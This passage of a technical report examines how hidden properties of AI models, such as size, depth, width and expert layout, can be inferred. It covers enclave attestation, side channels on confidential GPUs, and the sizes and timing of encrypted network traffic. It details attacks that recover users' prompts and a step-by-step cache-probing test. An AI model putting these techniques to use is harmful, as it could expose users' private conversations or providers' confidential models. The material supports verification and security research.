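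The Gemini pilot shows that a single GPU report can help put an upper limit on a model's size. Google has not published the size of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but Trask and colleagues report that it ran on one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. If all the weights were on the GPU, the model has at most 160 billion parameters at 4 bits, 80 billion at 8 bits or 40 billion at 16 bits. Trask and colleagues also describe the weights as "uncompressed". If that means 16-bit numbers, the maximum is 40 billion, but it may only mean that the files were not zipped.

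*TRUCE* (2024), an earlier proposal for private benchmarks, claims that an enclave can hide both the weights and the architecture from the benchmark's owner. An enclave could plausibly hide how the layers are arranged, but an owner who knows what hardware is used can still calculate an upper limit on the model's size. Trask and colleagues leave methods for masking a model's internal architecture to future work.

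### The Pour Demain trial

Pour Demain's trial used GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters, so the ceiling can be compared with a known size. The trial ran on eight H200s, which puts the ceiling at 1.13 trillion parameters at 8 bits and 2.26 trillion at 4 bits. Using the ceiling to estimate the model's size would therefore overstate it by a factor of about 1.5 or 3. The available account of the trial comes from McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company, Tinfoil, supplied the enclave platform.

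At 16 bits per weight, a model of this size takes up 1,488 gigabytes, more than the eight GPUs hold. An auditor who knew the parameter count could therefore conclude that the weights averaged at most 12 bits each, again assuming they were all in GPU memory. 8-bit weights would leave 384 gigabytes for working memory.

The trial grew out of work by Alejandro Tlaie, then at Pour Demain. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that evaluators need to understand a model's internals to find hidden risks. In the design that McCann-Sayles and Verma describe, the auditor can record activations, alter them to steer the model, see which experts handle which tokens, and measure how sensitive the output is to each part of the input. The weights stay in the enclave, and the auditor's exports are monitored and limited by rules.

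The trial shows that this kind of audit can run inside an enclave at a tolerable speed. It doesn't test whether a lab's secrets would stay safe, because the model it used, GLM-5.1, has been available under an open licence since April 2026, according to SemiAnalysis.

An auditor's tools could reveal much more about a secret model's architecture than the attestation does. A recorded activation for one token is a list of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the model's width. Recording one from every layer also reveals the depth. For the introduction's example model, the auditor would receive 80 lists of 8,192 numbers, which is enough to estimate the parameter count. The auditor also needs to know the width beforehand to steer a model by adding to its activations, because the list it adds must have the same length. Records of the experts' work show how many experts there are and how many handle each token.

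A lab can limit this by releasing only results computed from the activations. For example, a score for how strongly the model represents some concept is a single number regardless of the model's width. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface of this general kind, which would give evaluators analytical signals without the raw parameters and control what leaves the enclave. The paper describes the underlying hardware as ready for production, but the interface still has to be built and tested.

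The recording tool also changes how the model runs. Normally the main processor uses one instruction per token to start a prerecorded sequence of operations on the GPU. With the tool, the processor must issue each operation separately, which McCann-Sayles and Verma say means hundreds of instructions per token. In a test they report, turning on confidential computing slowed the model by 11% with the prerecorded sequence and by 33% without it. The extra instructions also increase traffic between the processor and the GPUs, and the host can observe this traffic even though the enclave encrypts its contents.

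## What can be observed around a running enclave

The operator of a server can watch several signals while an enclave runs on it, including traffic between the processor and the GPUs. The operator may be a cloud company that rents machines to the model's developer, or it may be the verifier, if the prover and verifier agree to run the prover's enclave in the verifier's facility. A verifier that runs the server can learn more than a cloud company, because it also writes the queries and can repeat them as often as it likes.

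*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes the attacker that the confidential mode of NVIDIA's H100 GPU has to withstand. The attacker may control the host's operating system and boot firmware, read and alter the traffic between processor and GPU, and remove the GPU from the machine. Opening the chip to probe its insides is out of scope, partly because doing so would probably destroy it.

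### One query through a confidential server

A confidential GPU server has two protected areas: the encrypted memory of a virtual machine on the main processor, and a region of GPU memory behind a firewall. Data moves between them through a staging buffer in ordinary memory, which the operator can read. The sender encrypts the data first, but the operator can still see how much is sent and when.

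| Step | What the operator may still see |
|---|---|
| The virtual machine reads the encrypted weights from disk | Which disk sectors it reads, and in what order |
| It stores them in its own memory | When it asks for more memory, and which pages it uses |
| It copies them to the GPUs | The amount and timing of the copies |
| It splits the text of a query into tokens | Which memory pages it uses |
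| It sends commands to the GPUs | Some message headers, and the timing |
| The GPUs compute | Power and heat |
| The GPUs exchange intermediate results | Possibly the amount and timing of the traffic |
| The processor collects the new tokens | A small transfer for each step |

*SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) explains the memory and disk signals for TDX, Intel's technology for encrypted virtual machines. The host provides the virtual machine's disk, so it sees every request for a sector. It also manages the virtual machine's memory, so it can learn which pages (blocks of usually 4,096 bytes) the virtual machine uses, although it can't read their contents.

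Gu and colleagues found that the H100's driver encrypts the body of its control messages but not their headers, which sometimes reveal the message's type. They also timed 4,394 small memory transfers and found that those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes. These messages manage the GPU. The model's weights travel by another path, run by closed-source software that Gu and colleagues could not inspect. They infer that this software also encrypts the data and places it in a shared buffer.

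In the last transfer in the table, the processor collects new tokens after each step. When Yin and Wang (2026) ran a server with 128 simultaneous requests in *The Serialized Bridge*, this transfer was about 512 bytes, or four bytes per request. An operator who could measure its length exactly could therefore work out how many requests the server was handling together.

### How layers show up in the traffic

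A server normally copies the weights to the GPUs once, at start-up, and keeps them there. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that common serving software stores the weights in large continuous blocks and uses them in a predictable order. Someone who captures the raw data can therefore find the layer boundaries and the shapes of the matrices without the software's records.

The sizes of encrypted transfers alone could reveal much of the same structure. The introduction's example model has 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and two bytes per parameter, so each attention matrix takes up 134 megabytes and each feed-forward matrix takes up 537. If the server copied one matrix at a time, each layer would appear as four transfers of 134 megabytes and two of 537, and an observer could count 80 repetitions. The width is less certain because the observer may not know the number format. The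 smaller transfer is exactly 134,217,728 bytes, which fits a square matrix with 8,192 rows at 16 bits per parameter or 16,384 rows at 4 bits. The observer can rule out 8 bits because the number of rows would not be whole.

Confidential mode makes this pattern harder to see. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, traced a transfer of 8.25 gibibytes (8.9 gigabytes) and found that the software had cut it into pieces of about 517 kilobytes, the size of the staging buffer. An observer would see thousands of equal pieces and have to infer the matrix boundaries from pauses or shorter pieces. Software that copies several files in parallel would also mix pieces from different layers.

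The total size is harder to disguise. Yin and Wang loaded GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI whose files take up 59 gibibytes (63 gigabytes). At 4 bits per parameter, that is 127 billion parameters, close to the 120 billion in the model's name. An observer who assumed 16 bits would estimate 32 billion. Loading time is a much worse guide, because it ranged from 8.4 to 287 seconds on the same machine, depending on the loading software.

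Once the model is running, the number of commands can also reveal its depth. Asad and Grunseid built a test program that imitates a model with 36 layers. Each layer needs five matrix multiplications and the output needs one more, so the processor issues about 181 commands per step. An observer who knew this pattern could work out the number of layers from the command count. A prerecorded sequence needs only one command, whatever the model's depth. Asad and Grunseid measured speed and did not test whether an operator outside the virtual machine can count these commands.

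Some servers also move the stored context of a conversation to the processor's memory and fetch it back later. In the textbook design, a model stores two lists of $d$ numbers per layer for every token, where $d$ is the width. With $L$ layers and two bytes per number, this takes

$$2 \cdot L \cdot d \cdot 2 \text{ bytes} = 2 \times 80 \times 8{,}192 \times 2 \approx 2.6 \text{ megabytes}$$

per token for the example model. Suppose a verifier sends a prompt of 1,000 tokens and later sees 2.6 gigabytes return to the GPU. It can calculate that $L \cdot d$ is about 655,000. If it also knows from the weight files that the model has 64 billion parameters, it can use the formula $N \approx 12 L d^2$ to find a width of about 8,192 and a depth of about 80.

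Many recent models store less than this because several attention heads share the same stored numbers. If the example model's stored context were eight times smaller, the same calculation would give a width of about 65,000 and a depth of about one, and the observer would at least notice that the model didn't follow the textbook design.

### Earlier attacks that recovered architectures

Before confidential GPUs existed, researchers had shown that hardware traces can reveal a network's structure. Cache Telepathy, a 2018 attack, inferred the likely dimensions of the matrices from how a matrix-multiplication library used a processor's cache.

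*Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019), whose method became known as DeepSniffer, applied the idea to GPUs. The attacker watches the link between the processor and the GPU to see how much data the processor copies and when each GPU operation starts and ends. The attacker also watches the link to the GPU's memory to see how much each operation reads and writes, and how many operations run before a later one reads the result. A long gap between writing and reading suggests a residual connection.

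*Hermes Attack* (2020) describes an attacker who attaches a device to PCIe, the standard link between processor and GPU, and reads the packets sent over it. The packets were not encrypted, so the attacker could rebuild the whole model, weights included, and the copy was as accurate as the original. All three attacks targeted image classifiers such as VGG and ResNet, which are thousands of times smaller than a frontier language model.

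A confidential GPU blocks Hermes in its original form, because the packets' contents are encrypted. It only partly blocks DeepSniffer. The operator can't easily watch the H100's memory, which sits in the same package as the processor chip, but may still be able to see the size and timing of copies over PCIe. Encrypting a CPU's memory doesn't prevent cache attacks like Cache Telepathy, but these attacks would reveal little about a model whose matrix multiplications run on the GPU.

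Other attacks relied on the GPU's own measuring tools. The 2024 survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* lists a 2018 attack that used performance counters and timing to infer the number of neurons in a network. Asad and Grunseid report that NVIDIA's confidential mode switches off detailed profiling and limits the GPU's fine-grained timers to prevent such leaks.

### Where the overhead sits

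Measurements of the overhead show which activities cross the boundary between processor and GPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) tested H100s, and *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) tested an H200, both from NVIDIA's Hopper generation. Yin and Wang tested the B300, and Asad and Grunseid tested the B200, both from the newer Blackwell generation.

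| Study | GPU | Workload | Lost throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Language-model inference | 4–8%, less with larger batches |
| Schambach and colleagues | H200 | Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters | 63% for single requests, 35% for batches of 64 |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Dense models | 13–14% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Mixture-of-experts models | 25–28% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Tuned servers | 1–3% |
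| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Servers with standard settings | 30–40% |

The results differ so much partly because the overhead depends on the software and on how long each step takes. A small model on a fast GPU finishes a step quickly, so a fixed delay makes up a larger share of the time. This probably explains part of Schambach and colleagues' high figures. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports a fairly stable gap in throughput, but its larger model reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests in confidential mode. Both Blackwell studies come from companies that work in confidential computing, and many of Yin and Wang's figures come from single runs.

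Both Blackwell studies found that confidential mode hardly slows the computation itself. A large matrix multiplication on the B300 ran at 99.8% of its normal speed, and a chain of 96,000 multiplications took 0.1% longer. The overhead arises when something crosses the boundary. In Yin and Wang's slowest well-controlled test, one kind of small copy took 1,389 microseconds in confidential mode, compared with 32 otherwise, and 1,138 such copies accounted for nearly all of the slowdown.

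Asad and Grunseid found that each command takes at least 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, but Yin and Wang found that issuing commands one by one slowed both modes equally. This disagreement matters little here because commands and copies cross the same link.

The link between processor and GPU is the most informative boundary for an operator, because anything that crosses it may be visible to the host. Crossing also takes extra time, while work that stays in GPU memory runs at full speed and out of the host's sight. Reducing the number of crossings therefore improves both speed and secrecy. When Asad and Grunseid's test program recorded each step in advance, the time per step fell from 2.41 to 1.04 times the normal value, and the separate commands for each layer disappeared.

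Confidential mode could also make the remaining transfers easier to tell apart. Yin and Wang found that copies that normally overlap have to wait for each other in this mode, so an observer might see them one at a time. This is an inference from performance data, and nobody appears to have tested it as an attack.

### Which experts a model uses

Unlike a dense model, a mixture-of-experts model reads different regions of memory depending on the text. Someone who can see which regions it reads can work out how many experts it has and how many are used for each token. A verifier can learn the same two numbers from a public circuit.

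Which experts ran is easiest to observe when the experts are in the main processor's memory. *MoEcho* (2025) recovers the sequence of experts on such systems by checking which experts' pages return to memory after each token. *GATEBLEED* (2025) uses the power-saving behaviour of a processor's matrix unit. It identified which of two experts had run with 100% accuracy when one had 24 layers and the other at most 16, but the signal weakened as the experts became more alike. Most large models have experts of the same size, so this result may not apply to them.

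When the experts stay in GPU memory, the host can't observe them this way, but it may still detect that the model has experts. Yin and Wang found that choosing experts causes extra small transfers between processor and GPU at every step. After they changed the scheduling to avoid most of the overhead, about 5% remained for a mixture-of-experts model and about 1% for a dense one.

Most experiments on expert selection try to recover the user's text rather than the model's design. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) states its main finding in its title but does not cover how an attacker would obtain the selections. Even the total number of tokens each expert receives can reveal information about the input. In *CipherGenome* (2026), a system for analysing encrypted DNA, a coordinating machine needs these totals. Using 192 of them, a simple classifier achieved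 54.9% accuracy in identifying which of 16 groups of organisms a sequence came from, compared with 6.25% by chance.

These text leaks matter for verification when the prover operates the server and the verifier's test questions are secret. Jo and colleagues recovered both prompts and answers almost perfectly from a TDX virtual machine by watching which weights the model skipped. They needed to monitor only 100 neurons in the first layer, which slowed the server by 3.7 to 7.2%. The attack requires a copy of the weights, which a prover has for its own model but a verifier facing a secret model doesn't. It also requires a server without GPUs and software that skips inactive neurons, so a prover couldn't use it on an ordinary GPU server.

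The step that splits text into tokens is exposed on GPU servers too, because it normally runs on the main processor. *OTRO* (2026) describes TDXRay, an attack that reconstructed prompts with over 90% similarity from the memory locations this step used, even though the memory stayed encrypted. The usual defence is to make the pattern of memory accesses independent of the text.

Two recent attacks work on the GPU itself. *PAGE404* (2026) uses delays in moving memory pages to distinguish the prefill and decode phases of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, and estimates the number of tokens with an average error of 4.6. *SparLeak* (2026) targets models that attend to only some earlier tokens, and recovers generated tokens with an average success rate of 87.3%. According to Gu and colleagues, attacks on GPUs typically assume that attacker and victim share direct access to a GPU. An operator who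 assigns a whole GPU to one confidential virtual machine doesn't have that access.

### Traffic between GPUs and power use

A model that is too large for one GPU creates traffic on NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between GPUs. When each layer is split across GPUs in the usual way, the GPUs combine their results twice per layer, and each result has $d$ numbers per token. The traffic per token therefore grows with $L \cdot d$, the same product that the stored context can reveal.

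Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic in confidential mode, but an operator might still be able to measure its volume. *NVBleed* (Zhang et al., 2025) reports that NVLink's timing and performance counters reveal communication patterns, even between virtual machines in Google's cloud. These signals were enough to identify which of 18 applications, including deep-learning programs, was running. This doesn't show that the same counters are readable in confidential mode. On the B300, however, the host runs the software that controls the NVLink switches, and Yin and Wang note that the customer can't yet verify that software by attestation, so the operator could look for such measurements there.

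Power use remains visible because encryption doesn't change how much electricity a computation needs. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) inferred the layers and attention heads of publicly available transformers from a GPU's power and temperature readings, which they could access without special permissions. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode leaves energy use unchanged or slightly lower, since the GPU spends more time waiting. The signal could therefore survive in confidential mode, although Chaudhuri and colleagues did not test a confidential GPU.

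An operator would need fast measurements to see individual layers. If a model with 80 layers produces a token every 30 milliseconds, each layer takes less than 0.4 milliseconds. A building's electricity meter is far too slow to distinguish layers, but it could show when the server is busy and perhaps distinguish long stretches of prefill from decode.

### What researchers have tested on confidential GPUs

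*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, May 2026) surveys confidential computing for AI and concludes that nobody had yet systematically studied the side channels of language models inside enclaves. It lists leakage during token-by-token generation as an open problem. Jo and colleagues filled part of this gap in August, when they published their attack on a TDX server, but that attack recovers text from a known model running on a CPU. No published experiment appears to have recovered the architecture of a hidden language model from a GPU in confidential mode.

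The performance studies don't show that such an attack would fail. Schambach and colleagues exclude side channels from their threat model, and Asad and Grunseid assume the hardware's protection works.

Drean (2025), in *What About Side-Channels?*, is more optimistic. He is a co-founder of Tinfoil, the enclave-hosting company behind the Pour Demain trial's platform, and wrote his doctoral thesis on defences against side-channel attacks. He argues that nobody has demonstrated the kinds of GPU side channel that would threaten Tinfoil, and that the CPU is an easier target. Tinfoil also runs only its own code on its machines and can limit how many measurements an attacker collects about any one request.

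These precautions protect a hidden architecture less than they protect a user's prompt. Controlling the machines doesn't help when the operator is the one observing them. Limiting measurements works for prompts because each prompt is processed once and then discarded, but the architecture stays the same for every query, so a verifier that hosts the server can keep measuring for months and average out the noise.

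## Response timing and query patterns over encrypted connections

Someone without access to the server, such as an internet provider or another user of the same wireless network, can watch the connection that carries queries and replies. A remote verifier sees more because it can decrypt the packets and match each one to its text.

### Why encryption leaves the shape of a reply visible

A model takes a small but noticeable time to compute each token of a reply. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) explains that most services send each token as soon as it is ready, so that users don't have to wait. The reply therefore crosses the network as a stream of small packets, with longer gaps where the computation was slower.

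TLS, the encryption that protects web traffic, barely changes a packet's length. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, write the relation as

$$\text{size(ciphertext)} = \text{size(plaintext)} + C,$$

where $C$ is a small constant. An eavesdropper who knows $C$ can calculate how many characters each packet holds. Take the sentence "I have an itchy rash", an example from Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?* If each token includes the space before it, the lengths are 1, 5, 3, 6 and 5. Some services resend the whole reply so far with every new token, which gives 1, 6, 9, 15 and 20. Subtracting each length from the next recovers the first list.

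Services differ in how many tokens they send in each packet. McDonald and Bar Or estimated one for OpenAI's own service, 4.4 for Alibaba's models, 6 for Claude 3 Haiku, 17.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 55 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Larger groups give an observer fewer and coarser measurements, but a packet's size may still show how many tokens it holds. Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, found that the Claude 3 service wrapped each token in about 150 bytes of formatting, so packet sizes fell into clear steps. They could tell two queries apart by the delays between packets 60% of the time, and every time after they used the sizes to count the tokens and corrected the delays.

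### Earlier studies of packet size and timing

In the first studies, researchers tried to recover what people were discussing. Token lengths alone leave too many possibilities. For example, a sentence with two missing nouns, one of four letters and one of five, has nearly 800,000 grammatical completions. Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to translate a list of lengths into a likely sentence, using the previous sentence as context and samples of the assistant's style. The model accurately reconstructed 29% of an assistant's responses and inferred the topic of 55%. Several providers have since added random padding to their packets.

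Response times can also reveal how a provider runs its model. Carlini and Nasr timed the first 100 tokens of GPT-4's replies to easy requests, such as counting from 1 to 100, and to hard ones, such as writing a program that checks for prime numbers. The June 2023 version took equally long for both. A preview version of GPT-4 Turbo answered the easy requests 10% faster than the hard ones, and the April 2024 release answered them twice as fast. OpenAI had evidently introduced a technique that saves work on predictable text, and outsiders could detect it by timing the replies.

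Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Have Rhythm*, tested whether timing could identify a model. They instructed six small models to repeat the same text on the same GPU, so neither the words nor the hardware could explain any difference. The models still differed in speed, how often they paused and how regular the pauses were. Alhazbi and colleagues then trained a classifier on 36 timing and size features and tested it on 16 small models and 10 proprietary ones. They report that it stayed accurate over remote connections and virtual private networks. They hoped to give customers a way to check which model a provider was running.

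### The Pouryousef benchmark

These studies used different data and assumptions, so their results are hard to compare. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of inference under the same conditions. The observer records only the time, size and direction of each packet and tries to identify the model, the category of prompt, or the task that a group of AI agents is working on.

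For the first two, they wrote 60 prompts, ten in each of six categories: summarisation, code generation, mathematical reasoning, logical reasoning, technical explanation and adversarial requests. They sent each prompt to each of ten open models, with roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters, in 100 separate sessions, for 60,000 interactions in total. They calculated 176 statistics from each recording and dropped eight that never varied. They used the remaining 168 to train a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, and tested it on prompts it had not seen in training.

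For the third, groups of two to five agents worked on tasks in ten categories, such as bargaining, fixing software bugs and analysing contracts, with 15 tasks in each. Either the agents all communicated directly with each other (the graph) or a central planner coordinated them (the star). Every agent used the same model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, so differences in traffic came from the work and not the model.

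The abstract and introduction give higher accuracies than the detailed results:

| Target | Random guessing | Abstract and introduction | Detailed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 10% | 97.7% | 95.67% |
| Prompt category | 16.67% | 76.7% | 67.37%, from reply traffic only |
| Multi-agent task | 10% | Up to 90.7% | 85.3% (graph), 86.0% (star) |

The figures for models and tasks are balanced accuracies, which weight each model or task category equally. Pouryousef and colleagues do not explain the differences between the columns. The detailed figures are safer to rely on because the paper describes the features and test procedure behind them.

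The number of multi-agent runs is also inconsistent. The abstract and introduction give 2,838, while the methods section describes 4,070 successful runs, of which 3,970 had usable recordings. The larger number is more credible because it comes with a count of failures and discarded recordings and fits the design's maximum of 4,500 runs. It is unclear which set of runs produced the headline accuracy.

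#### Which features identify the model

Pouryousef and colleagues sorted the 168 features into six families. For each family, they trained one classifier on that family alone and another on the other five. A burst here is an unbroken run of data packets in one direction.

| Feature family | Features | Accuracy with this family only | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursts | 75 | 94.17% | 86.33% |
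| Packet size | 21 | 87.83% | 95.83% |
| Timing | 28 | 66.50% | 95.67% |
| Packet order | 22 | 48.00% | 95.83% |
| Rate | 12 | 47.83% | 97.33% |
| Volume and direction | 10 | 30.17% | 96.33% |

Burst features are the only family whose removal lowers accuracy below the 95.67% achieved with all features. The other families mostly repeat information already in the bursts. Hiding only packet sizes or only timing would therefore still let an observer identify the model.

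A second analysis measured the leakage in bits. Identifying one of ten equally likely models takes 3.32 bits. The number of bytes per burst in the reply supplied 3.02 bits, and the gaps between packets supplied 1.68 bits.

Much of this information may have little to do with the neural network. The size of the smallest burst in a reply hardly varied for any one model but took eight different values across the ten models. An observer who assigned one model to each value could identify the model about 80% of the time from this size alone. Pouryousef and colleagues suggest that this size reflects how the serving software streams text, ends a reply or adds metadata. For example, if the software included the model's name in each message, a longer name would make a longer packet.

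The classifier's errors also suggest that it detects more than a model's architecture. Two of the models have the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 architecture, but one had further training in scientific reasoning. The classifier correctly identified all the recordings from one and 96.7% from the other. Most of its mistakes were confusions between a Phi model and a Llama model, which have different architectures. Pouryousef and colleagues conclude that the fingerprint reflects the whole deployed system, including its training, tokenizer and serving software.

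#### Prompts and agent tasks

To identify prompt categories, the researchers trained a separate classifier for each model. Request length offered a shortcut for recognising summarisation, since the median summarisation request took up 1,388 bytes, while the medians for the other categories ranged from 77.5 to 283. Accuracy was 51.68% with request traffic alone, 67.37% with reply traffic alone and 65.10% with both. The classifier most often confused code generation with mathematical reasoning, probably because the replies to both arrive at a similar pace.

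In the multi-agent results, the classifier could still use the order and timing of the work to identify the task after every feature based on packet size or volume was removed. It was right 54.0% of the time in the graph arrangement and 58.7% in the star. An observer who saw only one agent's traffic could identify the task 66.5% of the time in the graph and 78.0% in the star, and seeing up to four agents raised this to 84.3% and 85.9%. Accuracy was 83% when the classifier was trained and tested on the same arrangement, but fell to 52% when it was trained on one and tested on the other.

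#### How robust the model fingerprint is

Changing the conditions after training made the models harder to recognise. Rewording the prompts or adding instructions around them lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, gave accuracies of 75.0% at 0.3, 88.8% at 0.5 and 80.0% at 1.5. An observer who also trained on recordings from the new conditions could probably recover some of the lost accuracy.

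The number of candidate models mattered less. Accuracy fell from 98.5% with five candidates to 92.2% with twenty. With a simpler set of 35 features, it fell from 76.0% to 48.8% in the same test.

### Recognising a model is not measuring it

The classifier in this benchmark always picks one of the ten small models on its list, even if the traffic comes from a secret model with 500 billion parameters. It doesn't estimate size, depth or width, and even a correct identification provides at most 3.32 bits of information. If the classifier recognises a model, the observer has to look up its parameter count.

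The laboratory conditions were also favourable. All ten models were small and open, and ran on one server with two H100s. Pouryousef and colleagues recorded user traffic at the client's network interface, before the internet could disturb it. A commercial service, by contrast, handles many customers at once, and its load varies with the time of day.

To recognise a hidden model, the observer needs recordings of the same model on a similar serving system. Outside observers have no such recordings of a developer's unreleased model. If a provider secretly resells an open model, a verifier can download the same weights, but the fingerprint also depends on software and hardware, so the verifier's own server may produce a different one.

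A verifier could also compare a model's traffic signature over time to detect changes, as it can with a hash of the weights. Carlini and Nasr's results suggest that this would produce false alarms. They trained classifiers on one day's timing data and reused them for a month. The classifiers for Claude 3 kept working, while those for GPT-4 slowly got worse. For GPT-3.5, accuracy suddenly dropped to the level of guessing, which they attribute to a change in how OpenAI served the model. A verifier couldn't tell from timing alone whether a model had been replaced or was just being served differently.

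A verifier that only needs to recognise a known model can do so more easily by reading the model's replies. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese identify 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy from as few as eight carefully chosen queries. Hiding packet sizes and timing would not prevent this.

### What an eavesdropper learns from users' queries

An eavesdropper can't read encrypted replies, but it can learn about a provider's customers from the traffic. McDonald and Bar Or tested whether an eavesdropper could pick out conversations about one sensitive topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and mixed the resulting traffic with traffic from 11,716 unrelated questions. For 17 of the 28 models tested, their classifiers scored above 98% on a standard measure of how well they find target conversations while avoiding false alarms.

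McDonald and Bar Or also projected results for a case where only one conversation in about 10,000 is about the target topic. They report that for 17 models, an eavesdropper could find at least a fifth of the target conversations with 100% precision, meaning no false alarms. They warn that this is an extrapolation, and it is fragile. For four of those models, precision falls to 10.5% when the eavesdropper tries to find half of the target conversations. A single false alarm among about 2,300 unrelated conversations would be enough to cause that drop, because it scales up to between eight and nine false alarms for every target conversation found.

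Carlini and Nasr found weaker but useful signals in traffic from the ChatGPT website. From packet sizes and timing, they could tell medical questions from programming questions about 80% of the time. They could also identify a reply's language from among ten about half the time, compared with 10% by chance.

Traffic also shows how much a customer uses a service. If each packet carries one token, two million reply packets a day mean about two million tokens. Request sizes indicate how much text the customer sends. McDonald and Bar Or use an average of about 4.5 characters per token, so a request of 1,388 bytes contains at most about 300 tokens. An observer at the provider's connection could add up the traffic of all its customers to estimate the total workload, though the count would be less exact for services that send tokens in groups.

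### Detecting caching and speculative decoding

Users can learn about a service by sending related queries and comparing the delays. Many services use prompt caching, which speeds up replies by storing the intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reusing them when another prompt begins the same way.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, developed a test for this:

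1. Generate a prompt of 5,000 random letters separated by spaces. This fixes its length in tokens and makes it practically certain that nobody has sent it before.
2. Send it up to 25 times, so that it enters the cache.
3. Send a second prompt that shares the first 95% of the text, and limit the reply to one token. The delay then consists mostly of the time needed to read the prompt.
4. Repeat this 250 times, and compare the delays with those for 250 entirely new prompts.

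In September and October 2024, Gu, Li and colleagues found caching at 8 of 17 providers. At seven of these, different customers shared a cache, so one customer could in principle check whether another had recently sent a particular text. At least five providers made changes after the researchers told them about the results. A negative result is only weak evidence that a provider does not use caching, because the tests found no difference in delays even when DeepSeek's service reported that it had used its cache.

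The test also showed that text-embedding-3-small, an OpenAI model that turns text into a list of numbers, must be a decoder, assuming that it is a transformer. OpenAI had not disclosed this. In a decoder, each token depends only on the tokens before it, so stored results for the start of a prompt stay valid when the ending changes. In an encoder, each token depends on all the others, so a new ending makes the stored results useless. The model responded faster to prompts with a familiar beginning and a new ending, and its output changed with the ending, so it was not repeating a stored answer.

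There were also clues about the hardware. One earlier request was enough to reveal caching at most of the eight providers, but it took 25 for this OpenAI model. Gu, Li and colleagues suggest that OpenAI spread the requests over several servers with separate caches. Identical prompts also sometimes produced slightly different outputs, perhaps because they ran on different types of GPU.

Speculative decoding, another common way to speed up a service, changes how many tokens the server sends at once. A small model or a simple rule guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one step. If the guesses are right, several tokens leave the server together, and if they are wrong, only one does. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues, 2024) showed that packet sizes follow this pattern. An eavesdropper who knew that a user had asked one of 50 medical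 questions could identify which one with 77.6 to 100% accuracy at low temperature, depending on how the system made its guesses. At a temperature of 1.0, the range was 24 to 99.6%.

A user who chooses the queries can learn more. One system that Wei and colleagues tested looks up its guesses in a private collection of text. By writing prompts and watching which continuations arrived in groups, they extracted the collection's contents at over 25 tokens per second.

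Speculative decoding mostly makes a model's size harder to infer. If a model produces three tokens per step on average, it streams text about as fast as a model a third its size that produces one token at a time. An observer who doesn't notice that the tokens arrive in groups would therefore underestimate the model's size.

### Isolating one part of the delay

The reply delays that a passive observer sees depend on many factors at once. A verifier can separate these factors, as with proving times, by comparing queries that differ in only one respect.

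| What the verifier changes | What it keeps the same | What the difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the prompt | One-token reply, new random text | Time to read each extra token (prefill) |
| Length of the reply | The prompt's length | Time to produce each extra token (decode) |
| Whether the start of the prompt is new | The prompt's length, one-token reply | Caching |
| How predictable the reply is | The lengths of prompt and reply | Speculative decoding or similar techniques |
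| Time of day | The kind of query and its lengths | The load on the server |

Prompt length is the most informative of these. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, the time until the first token of the reply is roughly

$$T(n) = a + bn + cn^2.$$

The constant $a$ covers the network, the queue and other fixed delays. The other two terms correspond to the two parts of the operation count in the introduction. The term $bn$ is the time for the weights, and $b$ grows with the number of active parameters. The term $cn^2$ is the time for attention, and $c$ grows with depth times width.

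Suppose the introduction's example model runs on GPUs that together perform $4 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second, and that the fixed delay is half a second. With prompts of 20,000, 40,000 and 60,000 tokens, the verifier measures 1.21, 2.05 and 3.02 seconds. The calculation then takes three steps:

1. The delay grows by 0.84 seconds from the first prompt to the second and by 0.97 from the second to the third. The fixed delay has dropped out of both numbers.
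2. The second increase is 0.13 seconds larger than the first. Only the attention term can cause this, and it equals $2cn^2$ for $n = 20{,}000$. Attention therefore takes about 0.065 seconds for the shortest prompt.
3. The first increase equals $bn + 3cn^2$, so multiplying by the weights takes about $0.84 - 3 \times 0.065 = 0.645$ seconds for the shortest prompt. The remaining half second is the fixed delay.

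If the measured delay varies randomly by about 0.1 seconds, averaging 250 measurements at each length reduces the error in the 0.13-second difference to about 0.015 seconds. The formula is approximate because a short prompt may not keep the GPUs fully busy, and some models compare each token only with nearby ones, which makes the attention term smaller.

A passive observer could attempt a similar calculation by comparing the sizes of many users' requests with the delays that follow. The observer would depend on users sending enough long prompts, and couldn't tell which of them the service had cached. Request sizes would also understate the computation if follow-up questions relied on text already stored on the server.

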